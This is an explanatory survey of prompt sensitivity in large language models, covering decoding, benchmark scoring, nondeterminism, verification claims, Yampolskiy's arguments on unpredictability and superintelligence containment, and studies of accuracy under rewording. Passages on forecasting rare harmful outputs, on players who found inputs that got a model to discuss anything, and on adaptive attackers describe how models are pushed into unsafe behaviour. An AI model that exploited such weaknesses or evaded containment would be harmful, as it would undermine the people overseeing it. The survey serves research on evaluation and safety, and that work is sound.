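# Prompt sensitivity and unpredictable outputs in large language models, and what they mean for verification

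## How a prompt becomes an answer and a benchmark score

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents all run on such models. In these products, the prompt includes far more than the user's message. Developers put standing instructions (the system prompt) before the message and often add worked examples, retrieved documents or the earlier conversation.

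Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. A change preserves meaning if it should not alter the correct answer, such as different spacing, a paraphrase, or the same worked examples in another order. People expect the same answer when they reword a question, but language models do not always give it. This matters for testing because developers, customers and regulators use test results to decide what to trust a model with, and every test result comes from particular prompts. Researchers disagree about how much such a result is worth once the prompts change. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how a model produces an answer and how testers turn answers into a score.

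### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

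p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can choose.

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) works through the prompt "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". At temperature 1, these become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

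Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it picks "the" in about a third of runs. Lowering the temperature moves sampling towards greedy decoding. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding at that setting. The randomness in sampling comes from an algorithm that generates a sequence of numbers from a starting value, called the seed. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same draw.

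The program then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. An early difference therefore affects the probabilities of every later token. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent, where a few different tokens in the output can turn an order lookup into an escalation to a human.

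### One question from prompt to verdict

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions, called items, in 57 subjects. In one computer-science item, the model must choose the output of "a" + "ab" in Python 3 from four options: (A) Error, (B) aab, (C) ab and (D) a ab. Python joins the two strings, so B is correct.

Testers rarely send a model the bare question. The prompt that Jurafsky and Martin print opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Two solved questions follow, one on shifting bits and one on which of four functions grows fastest, each with its answer letter. The prompt ends with the Python question, its options and the word "Answer:" with nothing after it. The solved questions mostly show the task and the form of the answer. Jurafsky and Martin note that even examples with wrong answers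 can improve results.

The model now computes probabilities for the next token. Suppose they are 0.05 for A, 0.48 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.03 for D (invented numbers, chosen so that B and C are close). One scoring method takes whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the model's answer. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of models on Arabic and Islamic culture, uses this method. Here the answer is B, which matches the answer key, so the item is marked correct.

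Testers can also score the full text of each option. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes adding up the log probabilities of each option's tokens and choosing the option with the highest total. Long options tend to lose because each extra token adds another negative number, so some testers divide the total by the option's length.

A third procedure lets the model write its answer and then picks the letter out of the text. Evaluators have little choice but to use this method for many commercial models, because the companies do not give access to the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, used probabilities for models with public weights and generated text for the rest. This difference in method can affect the results. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not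 robust* (2024) compared five ways of reading off an answer and found that the predictions were not robust to the choice of method.

An open-ended answer, such as a reply to a complaint, can't be scored by matching it to a letter in an answer key. Testers instead use human raters or an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge also works from a prompt, and its scores can vary for the same reasons as the answers.

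Now change the prompt and leave the meaning alone. The changed versions below are illustrations and do not come from MMLU.

| Change | Original | Changed version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option labels | (A) Error (B) aab (C) ab (D) a ab | (1) Error (2) aab (3) ab (4) a ab | 2 instead of B |
| Wording | Asks for the output of the statement | "What do you get when Python 3 evaluates this expression?" | Still B |
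| Order of worked examples | Bit shift first, growth of functions second | Growth of functions first, bit shift second | Still B |

Anyone who knows Python would give the same answer to all of these. Suppose the numbered labels shift the model's probabilities, so that "aab" falls from 0.48 to 0.45 and "ab" rises from 0.44 to 0.47. A tester who takes the most probable label now records a wrong answer where the original prompt produced a right one. Such a change in the verdict on one item, between runs or prompt variants, is called a flip. The verdict can also be whether the model refused or complied with a request.

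With sampling at temperature 1, the same nudge only lowers the share of runs in which the model picks the correct option from 48% to 45%. These percentages are item success rates, or the probability that a model gets one item right. An item success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what varied. With greedy decoding, and ignoring hardware effects, the model in this example answers the original prompt correctly on every run, so its success rate over runs is 100%. If it fails only on the relabelled version, its success rate over the four prompt versions is 75%.

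### Three sources of variation

A tester who sees a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday has three things to check.

The prompt may have changed, possibly without anyone noticing. A support agent's software might add the current refund policy, the customer's account history and the date to the customer's message before the model receives it. If the customer types the same sentence on two different days, the model then receives two different prompts. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the whole assembled text so a tester can replay what the model received.

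When the temperature is above zero, the random draw can differ between runs of the same prompt. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but only by selecting one of many possible draws. Customers whose conversations use other seeds can still get different draws.

Small differences in arithmetic may also change the answer. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the group can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which alters the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change the output even with greedy decoding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

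Only the first of these is prompt sensitivity, and a careless experiment will mix it up with the other two. If a tester tries two wordings, samples one answer from each and gets two different answers, the wording may have had nothing to do with it. The way out is to run each wording many times and ask whether the gap between the wordings is larger than chance would produce. (A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged product name. In that case the tester has tested two models.)

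### From verdicts to a benchmark average

The benchmark average is the share of items that the model answered correctly. With a verdict v of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n items, it is

average = (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)) / n

A model that answers 12,726 of MMLU's 15,908 items correctly scores 80%. Each item counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. On a run that produces B, the Python item, with its 48% success rate, adds 1 to the total, just as a correctly answered item with a 99% success rate would. The total doesn't show this difference in success rates.

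How much a score shows about variation depends on what the tester repeated. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two common set-ups. Researchers either run the benchmark once with greedy decoding, or use sampling and usually report the mean accuracy over several runs. Many report a single run with a fixed seed to save computing time, but Yuan and colleagues warn that this can mislead.

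A single greedy run uses one prompt per item, no random draws and one hardware configuration, so it cannot show how varying any of the three would change the result. Averaging over sampled runs gives a better measure of the effect of random draws, but every run still uses the same prompt, and a small error bar can easily be misread as evidence that the wording does not matter. Testing the wording requires writing and running several versions of each item, which multiplies the number of runs needed. Even then, the average scores can match while the results on individual items differ. If 500 items change from right to wrong and another 500 change from wrong to right, the score stays the same.

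*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can guarantee that a given prompt is the best one for a task. A score from one prompt may therefore understate what the model can do. Testers could in principle remove the dependence on format, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes such evaluation as laborious and quite rare in practice.

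### Verification and three kinds of claim

Verification means showing, before anyone relies on a system, that it has a stated property. It is narrower than assurance, which Anwar and colleagues define as any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, including good development practice. Verification requires a definite claim, which determines what evidence would be enough.

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer customers, look up their orders and issue refunds. An average claim is about the model's mean result, for example, that it makes the right refund decision on at least 95% of customer messages. This claim can be true even if one customer in twenty gets a wrong decision, and even if slightly rewording the messages would change which customers those are.

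A tail claim is about how often a rare failure occurs, such as *the model refunds an order against policy in fewer than one conversation in 100,000*. A high average score does not establish such a claim. A test of a thousand conversations would most likely contain no such refund even if the true rate were one in 10,000, ten times the limit.

Claims about rare outputs also depend on the decoding settings. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy model of a support agent, with made-up logits, that chooses among four actions after the words "refund order please". The probability that it denies the request outright is 0.0008 at temperature 0.5, 0.019 at temperature 1 and 0.079 at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding it always looks up the order. A behaviour's elicitation probability is the probability that sampling the model on a given query produces that behaviour. For outright denial, it rises about a hundredfold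 between temperatures 0.5 and 2, with the query and the logits unchanged.

A universal claim covers every input in a stated set. An example is *for every customer message of twenty tokens, the model's greedy answer contains no other customer's address*. One counterexample refutes it. Testing every message is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of that length. Support for the claim would have to come from a proof about the model, or from a safeguard that blocks the forbidden output whatever the model produces.

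The word "greedy" is necessary in that claim because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unrestricted sampling has some chance of producing any text, including an address. A universal claim about a sampled model requires a rule that cuts off improbable tokens or a safeguard outside the model. Otherwise, "never" has to be replaced with an upper limit on the elicitation probability. Even a claim about greedy answers has to specify the hardware and software, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

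## Three views of what prompt sensitivity means for verification

Some people conclude from prompt sensitivity that nobody can verify a language model. Others blame the scoring and think the models are more consistent than the test results suggest. A third group takes a statistical view, accepting that single outputs vary and looking for regularity in how often failures occur.

### Yampolskiy's case against certainty

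Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) raises the most sweeping doubts. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He adds that statistical predictions can still do better than chance.

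His proof is about superintelligence and works by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
2. Suppose a person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy finds the same pattern in existing systems that beat people at one task. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its individual moves, only that it would try to win, which it did. From this he concludes that a 100% safe AI is impossible, though people can still work towards a safer one. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the definition and the proof.

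Step 3 is the weak point because it treats predicting a decision as the same as being able to reach it unaided. A poor chess player with a copy of a chess program can predict the program's next move by running the copy with the same settings. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's principle that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them, but that still allows prediction by running the program.

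Yampolskiy made a separate, earlier argument about verification in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). The paper defines a verifier as an agent that can check a proof step by step, starting from the axioms. The agent may be a mathematician, a community of mathematicians or a program. A proof can be trusted only as much as the verifier that checked it. That verifier can make mistakes, so it needs a verifier too, and so on without end. A program that checks itself doesn't stop the regress, because an error in it could make it wrongly report that it is correct. More checking therefore raises the probability that a proof is right but never brings it to 100%.

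Yampolskiy then extends the result to software, because checking a program is a special case of checking a proof. He thinks AI is even harder to verify, since it learns new behaviour and acts in situations its designers did not foresee. He also argues that an AI can itself serve as a verifier, so the regress applies to it directly. But he concedes at the end that probabilistic verification should give "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". He applies the same standard to his own argument, which he calls probably correct but not guaranteed.

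The regress is hard to fault, but it applies to every proof. It gives no more reason to doubt a proof about a language model than a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, and it would hold even if rewording a prompt never changed an answer. It matters here because of the standard Yampolskiy sets. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions on AI risk, reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview, in which he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, guaranteeing control would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a catastrophe. Such a guarantee would have to cover every input and every future version of the system, a standard that hardly any engineered product meets.

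### Whether the argument covers prompt sensitivity

Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2019 paper mentions prompts or language models, so any argument from prompt sensitivity to Yampolskiy's position has to come from others. The argument would be roughly that if nobody can tell how a model will respond to a rewording until someone tries it, then tests on some wordings cannot establish what the model does on the rest.

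Some passages support the inference. Yampolskiy quotes the observation that an AI less capable than people could still be unpredictable to them if it searches for solutions where they have difficulty looking. He also quotes Seshia and Sadigh's warning that it may be impossible to say exactly which features of a system's environment a verifier must model. For a language model, that environment includes everyone who might write it a prompt. Yampolskiy's later paper *On monitorability of AI* (2024) extends the general argument to foundation models, the large trained networks behind today's chatbots, and claims that nobody can reliably foresee some of their capabilities.

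The fit is still poor in two respects. First, the proof concerns systems smarter than the person predicting them, whereas many flips happen on questions the tester can answer easily, like the Python item above. Second, Deep Blue's surprising moves led to an expected result, whereas a model that changes its answer because the options have numbers instead of letters has changed the result itself. Yampolskiy's 2019 paper opens with a remark by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that distinguishes the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator, and this kind of flip looks much more like noise.

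### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no single procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used the same theorem to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains how the theorem works and where the argument goes wrong.

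If someone adds an unsafe line to the end of a program, the new program reaches that line only if the original program eventually stops. A procedure that could always distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible. But engineers want to know whether particular programs are safe, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving that for some of them. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, so anyone can predict what it will do. Researchers have also proved that a whole operating system is correctly implemented. CSER concedes that a complex program may still be unpredictable in practice.

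The obstacle to verifying a language model on its own is the number of prompts, not undecidability. If the developer limits the length of prompts and answers and uses greedy decoding, there are finitely many prompts and the model stops on each of them, so someone could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many, as with the shop's twenty-token messages. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again if the model is part of an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

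*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) identifies a different limit. It treats verification as finding a proof, within one fixed formal system, that a given interaction with an AI complies with a policy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper argues that compliant interactions can be arbitrarily complex, and that no fixed verifier can certify all of them. Anything a sound verifier does certify is still compliant. An operator could block everything else, which would lose some harmless answers without making the system less safe.

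### Randomised quicksort, and why a language model is different

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can predict each output, it doesn't follow that nobody can verify any property of the outputs, as an ordinary sorting program shows.

Randomised quicksort sorts a list by picking one element at random, called the pivot, and moving the smaller elements to its left and the rest to its right. It then repeats this on each part until no part has more than one element. If the list is 3, 1, 4, 2 and the program picks 3 first, it puts 1 and 2 on the left and 4 on the right, and finishes after four comparisons. If it picks 1 first and then 4, it needs six. Nobody can predict which steps a run will take, but both runs end with 1, 2, 3, 4.

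We can prove by induction that this always works. A list with at most one element is already sorted. Suppose quicksort correctly sorts every list shorter than n. When it sorts a list of n elements, both parts have fewer than n elements whichever pivot it picks, so it sorts them correctly. Every element in the left part is smaller than the pivot, and every element in the right part is at least as large, so the left part, the pivot and the right part together are in order. The proof doesn't depend on which element is the pivot, so it holds for every random choice, and we don't need to predict any of them.

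Mathematicians can also prove facts about the variation. For a list of 1,000 different numbers, the program makes about 11,000 comparisons on average and never more than 499,500. So even though the program's steps change from run to run, mathematicians can prove a claim about its result that holds for every run and a claim about its average speed.

A defender of Yampolskiy can fairly reply that there is no such proof for a language model. Quicksort's complete specification fits in a sentence: the output contains the same elements as the input, in ascending order. A shop can't write a comparable specification for a correct and helpful reply to a complaint. It could specify a narrower property, such as not including another customer's address, but it would still have to prove that the model's replies have that property for every prompt.

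The proof for quicksort was easy because somebody designed each step for a purpose, and the proof follows the design. Training set the billions of numbers inside a language model, so nobody designed each one for a purpose. Yampolskiy writes in the 2024 paper that developers have at least partly replaced engineering predictable systems with training a network and then experimenting to discover what it can do. Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answer, whereas random pivots change only the steps quicksort takes to reach a fixed result.

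So unpredictable outputs don't by themselves rule out verifying a property. Many properties of current language models may still be nearly impossible to verify, but the reason would be that they lack a specification and a proof, which varies by property. Without a proof, developers rely mostly on tests. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply engineering principles for high-risk computer systems and hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

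### The view that scoring creates most of the variation

All of this assumes that models change their answers when the prompt's wording changes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) doubt that this happens nearly as much as earlier studies reported.

Developers train chat models on many kinds of tasks, phrased in many different ways, so that users don't have to follow a template. Hua and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if such models failed whenever someone rephrased a question, and suggest that the problem is in how studies scored the answers. Many studies used a program that searches the output for an answer in an expected form, or compared the probabilities of the answer options. Both methods can miss a correct answer.

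For example, suppose a tester changes the option labels in the Python item from letters to numbers, and the model replies "The output is aab." A scoring program that looks for a number finds none and marks the reply wrong, so the tester records a flip even though the model answered correctly both times. An LLM judge that compares the meaning of the reply with the answer key would mark it correct. When Hua and colleagues scored answers with such a judge, most of the variation in accuracy between prompts disappeared, and the model rankings became much more stable.

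Hua and colleagues write about evaluation, not verification, but if they are right, some of the apparent evidence that verification is hopeless comes from faulty measurement, and a benchmark score would carry over to other wordings better than critics think. The remedy would be better scoring, which is far easier than proving theorems about a neural network.

Using a judge brings back the regress of verifiers in practice, because the judge is also a language model. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* lists the judge among the sources of variation, along with random sampling and brittleness to prompts. Hua and colleagues checked their judge by having people mark a sample of the same answers, and report that the majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. People make mistakes too, but a tester can find out whether a judge is good enough for a benchmark by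 measuring its error rate against careful human marking, without needing an infinite chain of checkers.

### The view that verification should be statistical

The statistical position needs neither perfect scoring nor steady models. It rests on the observation that large models combine predictable overall performance with surprising specific behaviour. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made this observation in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), before chatbots came into wide use.

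A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text from a broad collection. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so they can forecast it before they train a larger model. Individual skills can appear much more suddenly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full model with 280 billion scored 60%.

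Ganguli and colleagues compare model performance to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can jump while overall performance changes smoothly.

Those figures compare models of different sizes, not different prompts to the same finished model. But Ganguli and colleagues also describe surprises in finished models. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found inputs that got it to talk about anything. When the researchers asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got some of the facts wrong.

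Ganguli and colleagues saw the combination of predictable averages and surprises mainly as a danger. Predictable averages encourage companies to build and release larger models, while the surprises make the harm hard to foresee. Anwar and colleagues repeated the warning in 2024. But the combination also suggests a way to test models. If averages over many cases are regular, testers can study how often a behaviour occurs instead of trying to predict each case.

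In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful output. A tester who samples one harmless answer learns little about this probability. A query that produces dangerous instructions in one run out of 200 will usually look safe in a single test, but repeated sampling can distinguish it from one that never produces them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a set of queries grow in a regular way as the set gets larger, and they use this pattern to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

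This approach treats prompt sensitivity as something to measure. Each rewording is another query with its own elicitation probability, and when two wordings give different results, the tester has reason to sample both more times. The drawback is that the tester has to say which prompts the estimate covers and how common each kind is, because a failure rate for polite, well-spelled complaints may not hold for angry ones full of typing errors.

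This position overlaps with Yampolskiy's. He allows for statistical prediction, and Jones and colleagues do not promise certainty about any single output, but they differ over how useful a probability is. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while Jones and colleagues put the daily traffic of deployed models in the billions. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures every day. A shop might accept that many small refund errors, but a regulator probably would not accept that many answers explaining how to make a chemical weapon.

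### The questions on which the views part

If Hua and colleagues are right, changing the prompt has a small effect on accuracy for the tasks they tested, and reports based on rigid scoring are poor evidence of a larger one. Finding out how large the effect is under sound scoring requires scoring the same outputs with several methods, including human marking, and comparing the results.

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a preprint, argues that unpredictability is intrinsic to these systems because tiny rounding differences grow as they pass through the network. This argument applies to repeated runs of the same prompt. Sensitivity to wording could have other causes, and better training might reduce it. If developers can train it away, it is a weak basis for claiming that verification will always fail.

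Hua and colleagues measure sensitivity mainly through overall accuracy and the ranking of models. Their human markers gave the same verdict under all 12 prompt templates for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, whether the answer was right depended on the template. A benchmark average can stay steady despite these changes, but they would be a problem for anyone relying on the answer to one particular question.

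The six benchmarks that Hua and colleagues used test science, mathematics, factual knowledge and story comprehension, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model with steady accuracy on school science may still refuse such requests inconsistently, and complying with just one can do more harm than many wrong exam answers.

A forecast of rare failures is an estimate, but a claim about how rare they are needs an upper limit that holds with a stated confidence. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, but both had the same kind of queries. They did not study changes in what users ask, or attackers who adapt their prompts to the model. Such attackers look for the worst wording, so the failure rate on their prompts may be far higher than the rate measured on ordinary prompts.

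## How much accuracy changes with format, wording and example order

Published estimates of how much a meaning-preserving change can shift a benchmark average vary from a fraction of a percentage point to 76 points. The studies differ in which models were tested, how the prompts were changed and how the answers were scored. Hua and colleagues dispute only the scoring, so some of these results may hold even if their criticism is correct.

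### Early studies

Some of the earliest evidence came from prompts with worked examples. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Lu and colleagues with showing that the order of the examples affects performance. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues had already described three biases that help to explain this. Models are biased towards the answer that appears most often in the examples, the answer that appears last, and words that are common in ordinary text. If a prompt shows two positive film reviews followed by two negative ones, the bias towards the last answer makes the model more likely to call the next review negative. Moving the positive reviews to the end makes it more likely to call the next review positive.

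*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, describes a correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed. They gave the model an empty question such as "N/A", measured which answers it preferred, and adjusted its probabilities to cancel that preference.

In 2023 Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the symbols that separate parts of the prompt. The largest gap they found between equivalent formats was 76 accuracy points, according to Sadrieh, but this is a poor guide to the typical gap.

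In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions, and a person then removed wrong or incoherent rewordings (10% in one set of tasks and about 16% in the other). This left roughly 200 versions of each instruction, each of which they ran on 100 items.

One study tested whether models rank in the same order under different prompt wordings. It used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings diverge. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On fifteen harder reasoning tasks it was between 0.63 and 0.87. In a task about homophones, GPT-3.5-Turbo came first among four OpenAI models with one wording and last with another.

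Some of this may come from the scoring. For the harder tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the answer key character for character, a rule they call somewhat strict. But they added an example of the expected format to each of those prompts, which should have helped. The simple tasks came with their own scoring program.

Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the worst-performing wording. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from Meta, the best and worst prompts scored 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored only 9.38%. The larger model was no steadier than the smaller one, as the spread of scores across prompts, measured by standard deviation, was 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter version. These figures also come from Sadrieh's review. A worst-case score depends on how many prompts the researchers try, because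 each extra prompt can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

### Typos, padding and paraphrase in newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test of newer models. The researchers, most of them at Meta, made four kinds of changes to questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three of the six are from Meta's Llama family and three are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

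The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.64% and GPT-5 scored 73.97% with the original prompts.

| Group | Changes to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing short words, extra spaces, split or merged words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.08 to 9.42 |
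| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the start and end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.41 to 21.61 |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.79 to 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewording | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0 to 1.18 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score. Padding barely affected the two commercial models but sharply lowered the scores of some of the others. Paraphrasing made little difference to any model except GPT-5, and it raised the scores of two Llama models by up to 3.23 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

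Romanou and colleagues' headline figure is a fall in average performance of up to about 21%; the first version of their paper gave 12%. They don't say which result the new figure comes from, but two are close to it. Llama 3.1-8B lost 21.61 points when quotation marks surrounded the question, and Llama 3.3-70B lost 21.29 points on a programming test, averaged over several kinds of change. Neither result is a good guide to Claude Opus 4.5, whose average loss over the four groups was 2.58 points.

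The word-level changes are also harsher than "typos" suggests. By default, the program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and few customers write like that. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the open-weight models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as typos increased, so one or two mistakes in a message should lower accuracy less. Pairs of changes lowered accuracy more than single changes did, cutting Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%. The effect of a pair could also depend on which change the researchers applied first.

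Romanou and colleagues checked whether the four riskiest kinds of change had made any multiple-choice questions unanswerable. An LLM judge compared 2,400 altered questions with the originals and found only five that had lost something essential, for instance because a space had split the phrase "greater than". Three experts marked a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched the judge's 94% of the time.

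The word-level changes did much more harm on the programming test HumanEval, where Qwen-32B's score fell from 37.20% to 0.92% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 47.56% to 1.83%. The models' code often took the right approach but contained damaged words copied from the prompt. If the prompt splits the word "number" in two, a program with the same gap in a variable name will not run. A human programmer would fix the name without thinking, so this is a weakness, but a different one from misunderstanding the task.

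### Rankings and the share of variance due to prompts

Customers often use benchmarks to choose between models, so a change that hurts every model equally matters less to them than one that alters the ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each change, and the ranking differed in 63% of cases.

A ranking counts as changed even if only two nearly level models swap places, which can easily happen among six models. Rank correlation better shows how much the order moved, with 1 meaning that the order stayed the same and 0 meaning that the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.91 for changes to the spaces around punctuation, which left the order nearly intact, and 0.63 for changes to the line breaks around the question. A buyer choosing between two models with similar scores has reason to worry about either change, but the spacing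 around punctuation is unlikely to matter if one model leads by 20 points.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in whether answers are marked right or wrong comes from changing the prompt and how much comes from differences in item difficulty. They attribute roughly half to the prompt for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares include changes between right and wrong that cancel out in average accuracy.

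The shares are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a prompt once, so if GPT-5 answered differently because of a random draw, the difference counted as an effect of the prompt. They ran Claude at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness but not necessarily all of it, as the Thinking Machines experiment showed. The shares also depend on which changes the researchers chose, and harsher changes would raise them even if the models stayed the same.

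GPT-5's results need extra caution because it ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many testers use to save computing time. With more reasoning, it might have done better on both the original and the altered prompts. Of the twelve changes other than padding, ten lowered its accuracy by between 3.55 and 5.66 points. These ten include a persona, a paraphrase and extra spaces around punctuation; Claude lost only 0.19 points from the extra spaces. Such similar losses from such different changes may share a cause, perhaps in how GPT-5 presented its answers. The losses also varied across benchmarks. For paraphrase, resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval from 0.69 to 12.35 points, so a different choice of benchmarks could have produced a much smaller or larger figure.

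Romanou and colleagues found that written reasoning slightly reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost when prompts had typos, missing short words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell 2.79 points without reasoning, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and 2.38 points with it, from 93.02% to 90.64%. They also used another model to rate the quality of the reasoning. Ratings were lower when the prompt was damaged, and lower-rated reasoning was associated with more wrong answers.

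### When a synonym changes the question

Kostić and colleagues report a much larger effect of wording. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They used Llama 3.3-70B to make two altered versions of the benchmarks. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but changed the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

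On MMLU, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and the grammatical changes by 1.64. The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98 for the synonyms and 0.99 for the grammatical changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language.

However, some of the synonyms may change the meaning. In the paper's example, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more important for survival than others. The correct option is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, which becomes "Ladder of necessities" in the altered version. The wrong option "Expectancy-value", also a technical term, becomes "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might well hesitate over the new wording too. Llama was instructed to keep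 specialist terms but did not do so here, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of how often this happened.

The size of the losses fits this explanation. The eight models that scored 80% or more on the original questions all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, although they came from five developers and differed widely in size. We would expect similar losses and a stable ranking if the synonyms had spoiled roughly the same tenth of the questions for every model. Memorisation could produce the same pattern, since a model that had seen MMLU during training would lose its advantage when the words changed. Giving the altered questions to human experts would help separate the two explanations. If the experts also lost eight or nine points, the altered questions would be at fault.

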